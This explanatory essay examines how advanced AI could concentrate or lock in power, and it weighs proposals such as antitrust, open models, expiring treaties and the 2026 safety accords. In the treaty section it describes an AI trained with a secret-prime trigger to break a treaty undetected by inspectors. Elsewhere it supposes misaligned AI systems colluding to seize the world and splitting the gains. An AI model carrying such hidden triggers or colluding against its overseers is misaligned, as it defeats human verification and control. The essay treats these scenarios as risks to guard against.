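A leading government could try to stop its technology from being shared, but its own companies would want to sell their products abroad. Davidson expects AI to be most valuable at first when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI might instruct German workers to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks the effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends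 its existing controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might make the same effort more ruthlessly.

Theft could become harder when it mattered most. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems did all the research, because no people would know the secrets. Stronger AI would also protect the leader against hackers. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. This is a good reason not to count on theft, but it assumes that AI systems would keep secrets much better than people do. Secrecy also would not stop others from learning from products the leader sells.

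The leader's dependence on foreign suppliers gives other countries more reliable leverage over it. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. The supply of chips would limit further progress, and new chip factories and lithography machines take a long time to build. Davidson replies that a country might accept a large loss to become independent. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. But the losses need not be equal, and the output of a country that depended on a machine only the Dutch make could fall much further than its rivals' output. Such a country might do better to separate gradually, but that would give the others time to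 notice.

Coalitions against a leader face the difficulties that Qin exploited. Together, the second- to tenth-strongest countries could often have defeated the strongest, but they have seldom tried. A coalition against an AI leader would also have to keep its discoveries secret from the leader, which could otherwise combine them with its own. Secrets are harder to keep among ten governments than inside one project. Growth through trade makes resistance even harder to organize, because every country gains in absolute terms each year and there is no obvious time to act.

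The leader's own supporters have some reason to object. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and after seven such rounds only two people would be left. Members of the first bloc might foresee this and refuse to form it. Davidson doubts that this would protect the world, since a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop its citizens from splitting off.

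Countries that expect to lose their independence can also use force or the threat of it. Forethought's essay on world government suggests that other states could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless the leader gave them access to its model. That would restore the balance if it worked. Or they might steal the model, attack the project, or neglect safety to catch up. A private company's own government could also monitor it and take it over. A consortium of many governments would be the hardest project to restrain, because it would have fewer powerful opponents and might control the whole chip supply chain.

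A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson points out that a country with 90% of world output would normally lose its advantage once it ran out of new things to invent and the others caught up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, the others could not catch up even with equally good technology. A country with 60% of output might also be able to take much more than 60% of those resources if arriving first matters enough, but Davidson leaves open how much it matters.

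### Recent estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 essay for Forethought's newsletter that nonplus (2026) posted on LessWrong, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions were true, this scenario would contribute about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

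Most of the risk in the essay involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which the leader of an AI company takes control alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

The figures come from direct guesses and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Their ranges are wide, but they are still useful for comparing routes. If the essay is right, keeping several AI companies evenly matched addresses a fairly small part of the danger, and it matters more whether a president could use one of them to escape control by the courts and the legislature.

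The figure is much higher than Caplan's 5% for a lasting totalitarian world government. One likely reason is that nonplus's essay assumes superintelligence, which makes the kind of decisive breakthrough Caplan doubted much easier to imagine.

A small group controlling the future is also not quite the same as a world with one power. Two dozen rulers could belong to several rival governments, each with absolute control at home. Conversely, a consortium of democracies could outgrow everyone else while hundreds of millions of people still voted, and this would not count toward the 23%. But if those voters later lost control of the consortium, no rival would be strong enough to help them.

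## Can a world of many powers be locked in as well?

The future could become fixed even if no power ever conquers or outgrows the others, because a world of five governments that will never change is as locked in as a world with one such government.

### Secure at home

North Korea shows how long a regime can survive hostile neighbors even without AGI. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, longer than the Communists ruled the Soviet Union, and has twice passed power from father to son. It survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. South Korea is now more than twenty times as rich per person. By Caplan's reasoning, a sealed regime that falls so far behind should become easy for its neighbors to remove. But North Korea's neighbors have no safe way to overthrow the regime, and some of them don't want to. Its artillery can reach Seoul, and it has tested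 nuclear weapons since 2006. China sent troops to save it in 1950 and still prefers it to a united Korea allied with the United States. Many South Koreans also worry about the cost of reunification.

The regime still depends on people who could end it. Officers could stage a coup, an heir could choose reform as Gorbachev did, and China could cut off its fuel. With AGI, loyal machines could replace the officers and a copy of the ruler could replace the heir. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself.

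MacAskill expects that most subjects of such a regime would support it, because it could design them to. Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and it may eventually be possible to choose children's preferences too. The regime would have little need to monitor subjects who were certain never to rebel. Foreign rivals would also lose much of their influence, since a freer neighbor's prosperity would not make anyone want to emigrate.

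A regime could reach this position gradually, through MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose its periods of secure rule last 10 years, then 20, then 40 and so on, and it has a 10% chance of losing power in each. Seventeen such periods add up to 1.3 million years, and the chance of surviving them all is

0.9^17 ≈ 17%

A regime with the same 10% risk of ending in every decade would have practically no chance of lasting that long. If the risk halves each decade, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

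MacAskill's example of lock-in is a world government. In a divided world, rivals can keep a regime's risk of being overthrown above zero. If they have even a 0.1% chance of overthrowing it each year, it has only about an even chance of lasting 700 years, however secure it is at home. Rivals will not pose this risk if they cannot invade or are content to leave the regime alone.

Rulers might move toward lock-in without planning to rule forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in their Forethought paper that AGI could speed up both technological change and the wars and power struggles that follow from it. Leaders who wanted only to live out their natural lives in safety might therefore need unusually stable institutions. Much of the effort would be one-time work, such as setting up a system to vet every important AI. After that, leaders might be able to make their rule last hundreds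 of times longer with little extra effort.

### Holding a star system

Powers that settle other stars might lose the ability to conquer one another. The frozen division of resources that MacAskill describes could then extend to whole star systems, which would change hands only if their owners sold them or gave them away. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins will stay strongest. Auctioning star systems instead would favor whoever was richest at the time. The division could also come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach.

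The AI researcher Beren Millidge examined whether settlers could defend what they had claimed in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He assumes that two equally advanced civilizations fight with technology that known physics allows. Distance is the defender's main advantage. An attacker sees a target *D* light-years away as it was *D* years ago, and a laser beam takes another *D* years to arrive, so it relies on information 2*D* years old. A missile traveling at 90% of the speed of light can correct its course on the way, but a defender who sees the launch has a warning of

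D/0.9 − D

years, or about a ninth of *D*.

| Target | Age of a laser's information on arrival | Longest warning of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 8 years | 6 months |
| The far side of the galaxy (100,000 light-years) | 200,000 years | 11,000 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light-years) | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

A habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere after five million years. Defenders can nudge a missile slightly off course with far less energy than it takes to launch one. Invasion ships have to brake, which points their exhaust at the defenders and makes surprise difficult. Millidge concludes that a well-prepared civilization would be extremely hard to remove from its galaxy.

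Millidge is much less confident about neighboring stars, where he thinks attack and defense are "much more finely balanced", with a small advantage for defense. MacAskill's argument is about star systems, so it depends on the distances at which defense is weakest. Stars also move predictably, which makes anything built around them an easy target. Millidge recommends removing a star's hydrogen and living in billions of scattered, moving habitats. This would waste energy and slow communication, so settlers might have to give up some of a star system's value to defend it.

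War might also reduce the number of powers before any of them reach another star. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says war looks unlikely at some distances but not at others. Settlers on Mars would have months to move out of a missile's way, but everything in Earth orbit is close together and moving fast. He thinks several hostile groups would find it hard to share one solar system.

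Even without strong defenses, borders could freeze if everyone feared retaliation. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) assumes that no defense works every time, but points out that habitats at the edge of a star system and colony ships that had already left might survive a first strike. An attacker could therefore never be sure that nobody would be left to retaliate. The peace would be nervous, because the distances make it nearly impossible to verify another civilization's stated intentions. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* predicts that settlers will evolve into species so different that they distrust one another and arm themselves.

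### Treaties that enforce themselves

Rival powers could also lock in the future by agreement. Treaties are hard to rely on today because governments can break them when circumstances change. A declining power may even start a war because it expects a rising rival to break its promises later. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that AI could solve this problem. Governments that disagree could together design an AI to uphold a compromise between them and give it the military power to enforce that compromise. In MacAskill's version, two countries keep their own forces but verify that all their military and police AI systems will obey the treaty between them.

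Each side would have to know how the other's systems would behave in a crisis. Inspectors could test copies in simulated crises, including some in which breaking the treaty seems advantageous. But tests can miss a hidden trigger. A government could multiply two very large prime numbers, publish the product and train its AI to break the treaty when given the two primes. Inspectors could not work out the primes from the product, so they could never run the test that would reveal the trigger.

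For this reason, both Forethought papers rely on interpretability, which means reading an AI's goals and beliefs from its internal workings. Nobody can do this well enough for a treaty yet. Finnveden and his colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AGI could eventually build it.

Inspectors would also need to confirm that the AI they had examined was the one in use. They could take a mathematical fingerprint of its parameters and compare it with the software on randomly chosen machines. If 1% of a country's machines ran a disloyal version, inspectors who checked 300 machines would find at least one 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). Random checks would not find a secret army, so the treaty would probably have to cover chip factories and data centers as well.

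A pact of this kind can leave the world divided or unite it under a single power. If ten powers ban biological weapons, enforce the ban on their own territory, and can each withdraw with a year's notice, they are still separate powers. If they instead build one AI that commands all ten armies, settles their disputes and prevents anyone from withdrawing, they have created what Bostrom calls a singleton, even if they keep their flags and parliaments.

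A narrow treaty that nobody can leave falls somewhere in between. It settles only one question, but an enforcer that can stop ten powers from making biological weapons could probably stop them from doing many other things. Only its goals would keep it from doing so, and if the designers got those goals wrong, the signatories might be unable to correct them. An expiry date would reduce this danger, and MacAskill notes that a useful treaty need not last forever. A broader merger could also freeze the balance of power at the time of signing. If two powers built an AI to serve them in a ratio of 60 to 40, the weaker one could never overtake the stronger.

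### Rivals with similar AI

Power could stay divided while the powers became more alike. If governments and citizens everywhere relied on AI systems that gave much the same advice, people would have fewer real alternatives to compare or move to.

Jiang and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. On a numerical measure of meaning, the average similarity between two models' answers was between 71% and 82%. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes this kind of similarity to shared designs, similar training objectives and overlapping methods of refining models after initial training. It also cites research in which models' answers to creativity tests were much more alike than people's.

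Part of the similarity comes from the method, since any two answers to the same question share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs still passed the original study's main similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so the method does not explain all of the similarity. In a new test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of them compared it to a river. People might often choose a river too, but the original study had no human answers for comparison.

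How similar models are also depends on what is measured. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures. A score of 1 means two models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are as different as answers paired at random. The models scored 0.905 on overall meaning but 0.341 on one measure of shared wording. Between 2024 and 2026, 21 of the measures changed significantly, and models grew further apart on 14 of them. But their answers became more alike in overall meaning, which probably matters more for lock-in than word choice.

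*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) states its main finding in its title and cautions that simulating a population with several models is not the same as simulating several populations. Similarly, a government that consulted five AI systems might get something closer to one opinion than to five.

None of this research measures what the models would do with power. Two systems that both compare time to a river could still have different loyalties, one to Washington and the other to Beijing. They might also cooperate against both governments, as Cotra fears and as rival systems do in the scenario *AI 2027*.

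Both systems could gain from this even if they had different goals. Suppose each has a 20% chance of taking over the world alone, and together they have a 60% chance and would divide it equally. Cooperating gives each an expected 30% of the world (0.6 × 0.5), compared with 20% from acting alone. Each would have to trust the other not to expose the plot or take everything afterwards, but they might solve that problem as governments could, by building an AI to enforce the bargain. Cotra presents this cooperation as possible only if both systems are severely misaligned, and the research on similarity neither confirms it nor rules it out.

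### Too far apart to coordinate

Groups that spread through space could also become too distant to make decisions together, which Finnveden and his co-authors count as another form of lock-in. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. They cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach.

These groups might be free and peaceful, but they could no longer agree to ban anything everywhere. If each of a million independent civilizations had a one-in-a-million chance of torturing digital minds on an enormous scale, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. The others might not find out for thousands of years, and if defense were as strong as Millidge expects it to be between galaxies, some of them could not stop it.

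Settlers could agree on rules before they left. Finnveden and colleagues describe expeditions that carry perfectly preserved values and a procedure for settling differences if their descendants meet again. This would prevent some of the worst outcomes, but it would also fix the rules at departure, when people might know very little about the societies that would live under them.

### Which outcomes would be bad?

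Many people would welcome a permanent peace among societies that each live in their own way. Finnveden and his co-authors think that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever taking over, and that it might be good to protect basic rights permanently. They suggest institutions that resist all change except through processes people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection.

Division also changes the odds of extreme outcomes. Suppose every locked-in regime has an independent 10% chance of being cruel. Under a single world regime, there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under cruelty forever. With ten equal regimes, that chance falls to one in ten billion, but there is a 65% chance that at least one regime is cruel. On average, a tenth of the world suffers in either case. People who most fear a world with no good places should prefer ten regimes. Those who think no amount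 of happiness elsewhere could make up for a permanent tyranny might prefer one, because it has a 90% chance of avoiding tyranny, compared with 35% for ten.

Even a world of many free societies could stop improving. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly. If people lived indefinitely, or chose their children's moral convictions, they could preserve the mistakes of their time without a dictator forcing them to. Sandberg suggests that beings with different minds may one day discover kinds of value that people today cannot imagine, much as the earliest forms of life had no idea of justice.

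Permanent borders are therefore less worrying than societies that cannot change. If people can vote out their government, argue about what is right and move to another country, they can still correct many mistakes even if the map never changes. If they can do none of these things, having nine other powers in the world helps them little. A takeover by cooperating AI systems would be worse for people than either situation, because they would lose control under every government at once.

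## What could keep power contestable without a dangerous race?

Several rival powers offer little protection against lock-in if almost nobody inside them has a say. Proposals for keeping power contestable therefore have to leave many people with real influence as well as prevent any one power from dominating, and they have to do this without pushing the powers into a race.

### How many people should share power?

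Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many "powerholders" (people who collectively shape the future) are needed for the future to go nearly as well as it could. Its models suggest that the best number is between about 10,000 and 1,000,000, if powerholders differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do today.

In the main model, an auction of the resources of space follows an intelligence explosion. Three types of powerholder take part:

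- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct goal.
- Rivals want distant resources just as much, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or space that nobody has touched.
- Easygoers want a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way and don't care much about the rest.

Most people are easygoers. They bid up prices nearby, so distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. If *p* is the fraction of people who are bodhisattvas and *q* the fraction who are rivals, then *N* randomly chosen powerholders can expect to achieve

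p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. If it includes neither, the distant galaxies go to waste.

Another version adds destroyers, who would ruin everything if they could, for example by starting a chain reaction in the fabric of space. A single destroyer reduces the value to zero. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

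| Powerholders | Expected value with no destroyers | If one person in a million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

There are two other reasons to want many powerholders. First, a large group can fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a unit of spending on a private goal at 1 and a unit of spending on a shared good at *m*. If all *N* people give one unit to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains *N* × *m*, so the gain covers the loss when *N* is at least 1/*m*. If *m* is 0.001, that takes 1,000 people. Second, powerholders who are equals can correct one another's moral mistakes, even in a group of ten, whereas a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers.

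All these numbers depend on guesses. The essay puts the share of bodhisattvas anywhere from one in four to one in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up a quarter of humanity, ten powerholders would do about as well as a million, but if each were one in a million, even 10,000 powerholders would achieve only 1%. The essay calls its rate of destroyers a wild guess, and it is unclear whether one person could ever do so much damage. It suggests that the best number of powerholders is probably higher than the models indicate, partly because they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it.

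The model also measures how good a fixed future would be, since the auction happens only once. It leaves out whether people could later change their minds, which matters more for keeping power contestable. Readers who reject the bodhisattvas' goal have no reason to accept the percentages, though they could substitute their own ideal.

Even so, the model shows why counting poles is not enough. Two dictators who divide the world between them are two poles but only two powerholders, while a federation of 200 million voters is one pole with 200 million powerholders, as long as the votes count. Similarity among powerholders also matters, because a hundred colleagues who seized power together would probably share a background and an outlook, and so add much less variety than a hundred strangers.

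### One Western project or several?

Merging the leading AI projects in the United States and allied countries would end the race between them. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

A merged project's effect on the race with China is unclear. It could pool the West's computing power and might gain a long enough lead to slow down later. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, estimates that pooling would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

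A single project could make security better or worse. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a very large project has many employees and buildings through which a spy could get in.

The effect on power is easier to predict. A merged project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose a secret loyalty in its models, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to outsiders. It would probably work more closely with the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and resell the models, or forbidding the project to lobby politicians. Forethought argues that these safeguards would be weaker than competition, because a company needs customers to survive, while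 a very powerful project could abandon them.

This conclusion depends on which danger is greater. If AI systems take power for themselves, it hardly matters how people had divided it. Someone who considers this the main risk and thinks a merger would leave more time for safety work could reasonably favor a single project. Forethought doubts that a merger would save much time, because China would speed up and because regulation could restrain several Western projects even without a merger. The second reason looks weaker in late 2026, because the US government still relies mainly on voluntary promises.

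### Open models and antitrust

Developers can spread power by publishing their models. Small countries and independent researchers gain the most because they could not build such models themselves.

Open release does less to keep great powers level. Running many copies of a model takes many chips, so the United States, which has five times China's computing power, could get about five times as much work from the same free model. The best open models also trail the best closed ones by some months, so they shorten a lead but don't remove it.

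Nobody can withdraw an open model, which protects its users but is also the greatest danger. Users can strip out its safeguards, and if it could help someone make a biological weapon, one malicious user among millions might be enough. Developers who signed the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, recognized the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open models for research and safety (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The declaration offers no method for doing both. Developers could delay publication until defenders have used the model to find and fix weaknesses. That could work well for software, but it would not help against a weapon for which nobody has a defense.

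Antitrust law can limit a company's dominance without making a dangerous model available to everyone. Authorities can block mergers, break companies up or make them share what competitors need. In 2025 a US judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. The government had filed that case in 2020, and five years is far too long if a lead of a few months could become decisive.

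Antitrust can also work against safety. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, so AI companies that wanted to slow down together might need an exemption. Breaking up a leading company could add another competitor to the race. And antitrust works only where a government is stronger than the companies, so nobody can use it against a great power.

### Inventing better defenses

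Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* proposes changing which technologies people develop. He calls this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential development. Differential development means speeding up protective inventions so they arrive before the dangers they protect against. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and encryption. He points to Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and cantons still hold much of the power.

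The program's great advantage is that it doesn't require rivals to agree or anyone to slow down. A city that cleans its air is safer whether or not others do the same. Better protection against pandemics would also weaken the case for watching everyone to catch a bioterrorist.

Strong defenses can also keep bad governments in power, but some do this more than others. A fortified border protects a government from foreigners without helping its subjects, whereas encryption can protect the subjects from the government. Bostrom suggests that wider use of cryptography might make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control, and MacAskill recommends communication tools that would be hard for autocrats to censor. These tools would also hide criminals and terrorists.

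Defenses may also arrive too late. An AI system that can design a vaccine may already be able to design a virus, and companies will build general-purpose systems whether or not anyone has prepared for them. Governments can fund defensive research early, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that defenses will come before the threats.

### Dividing control inside an institution

Having several AI projects would give little protection if one official controlled them all, while a single project would be less dangerous if nobody could control it alone. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that how to design the institution governing a dominant AI project could be the most important constitutional question in history. It also argues that having several projects could remove much of the worry.

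MacAskill recommends that armed forces buy AI from several providers and that more than one branch of government oversee it. He also wants AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and security measures to limit even senior executives' access to those systems. An aspiring dictator would then need the cooperation of many people who could refuse or raise the alarm. These checks work only if the overseers are independent. A president who could dismiss the inspectors, ignore the courts and dictate terms to every provider could defeat all of them.

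Cotra would require AI companies to follow two rules. The first is to sell to the public any model they use internally. A company could then no longer keep a far more capable system to itself, and the government and competitors could use the same system to defend themselves. This would preserve a balance of power even if one company did all the inventing, so it may be easier than keeping several companies equally good at research. Keeping them equal would also leave each company less time for safety.

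However, the first rule would put powerful models on sale sooner, including to people who might misuse them. A company could not test a model carefully on internal work before releasing it. Access would also be unequal, because the company could run millions of copies on its own chips while charging others a high price. To be effective, the rule would probably have to cover price and quantity, and perhaps exempt models with dangerous biological abilities. Each exemption could give the company an excuse to keep a model to itself.

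Cotra's second rule is to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. Such a model would refuse to help its maker overthrow a government. But the rule protects people only as well as the law does. In a dictatorship, a law-abiding AI would enforce the dictator's decrees, and in a democracy, a ruling party might change the law first. A reader of Cotra's essay commented that governments are more likely to nationalize AI companies, wholly or in part, and that the executive branch could then decide what the models obey. This gap is serious because the largest routes to extreme power in nonplus's published estimates involved heads of government.

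Both rules would need someone outside the company to check compliance. Checking that a model is on sale is fairly easy, though inspectors would have to know about every model in internal use. Confirming that a model has no hidden loyalty is much harder, because nobody can yet reliably determine its goals.

A more ambitious proposal would give AI systems a place in the constitution. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society beside the people, the state and businesses. They want checks and balances among all four, modeled on the separation of powers and federalism. They argue that such systems already influence decisions about jobs, loans and public benefits, but do not claim that AI systems are conscious or should count as persons. Their framework could help lawmakers notice power that ordinary product rules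 overlook. However, a company's AI may not be independent of the company, so counting it separately could make power look more divided than it is. An AI that was independent might itself be dangerous. The framework also assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers little help where power is already concentrated.

Bostrom's idea of a singleton that contains a variety of societies is the extreme case of internal division. A superintelligent machine might enforce only a few basic conditions, such as security, and leave the rest to the societies. The singleton could even be a moral code with no ruler, whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed it, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

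However, the societies would stay varied only as long as the center allowed it, because if they could defend themselves against the center, the arrangement would no longer be a singleton. A universal moral code has a similar weakness, because anyone who found a flaw in it and acted on that discovery would lose the benefits of membership.

### Agreements that expire

Independent powers can also limit a race by agreement, without handing their forces to a common enforcer. A permanent treaty could lock in its authors' mistakes, so MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. If AI greatly sped up events, 20 years might be far too long, so MacAskill suggests that an agreement could instead end after computers had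 done a certain amount of work.

Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under temporary agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Expiry dates create a problem for agreements that restrain a race. If two countries know that a limit on AI training will end in 2046, each has reason to prepare for a race well before then. A country that gained strength in the meantime could also demand better terms or refuse to renew. It would help to start talks several years before the deadline and keep the limits in force during the talks, though a government could then extend the limits by stalling.

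Limits on claiming space resources could stop a country from turning a temporary lead into a permanent one. MacAskill suggests requiring international approval for large claims, or rules that take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such terms now because they consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely, though they hardly discuss the subject for the same reason. A promise made when little seems at stake may also be easy to break once space becomes valuable. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets any country withdraw with a year's notice.

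Agreements to slow AI itself face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Repeating the game can solve this. Suppose each country gets 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that cheats gets 5 in the year before the other side notices. Cheating gains 2 points once and loses 2 every year afterwards, because both sides then race, so a government that cares about the future should keep its promise. MacAskill thinks spying would expose cheating fairly quickly. Limits on building power stations or chip factories would be even easier to check.

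The calculation fails if one year of cheating wins the contest, since the other side could never retaliate. Agreements are therefore most useful before progress becomes that fast. A leading country could also reduce the stakes by promising to share the benefits. MacAskill argues that a certain 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. Most people would agree, because the last fifth would add little to their lives. But a ruler who values each additional gain as much as the last, like the rivals in the moral diversity model, would be indifferent between the two.

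### The accords of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Later reports name Musk's SpaceX instead of xAI.

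The accord sets out four layers of control. First, a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they hack into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor should test the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that in December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines, including the end of the month for hiring auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

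*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that a company that ignores the accord faces no stated consequences. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that it lets companies decide how much oversight they get. The accord mentions that laws might follow, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

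The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Government.nl's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI.

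The signers promise to develop a common framework for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks and to supporting independent testing "where appropriate". They also commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

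*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, a declaration that sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak to be effective. Without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, the declaration cannot restrain the race between them, though its testing methods could be useful if they later reach their own agreement.

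Both accords could make a joint slowdown easier, because companies that report incidents and let outsiders test their models have less reason to suspect one another of cutting corners. The outside auditors could also do some of the checking that Cotra's rules need. But neither accord limits the speed of AI development, requires companies to sell the models they use internally, or settles whom those models should obey. Regular meetings among the largest companies could also harm competition if they agree on standards that a newcomer cannot afford to meet.
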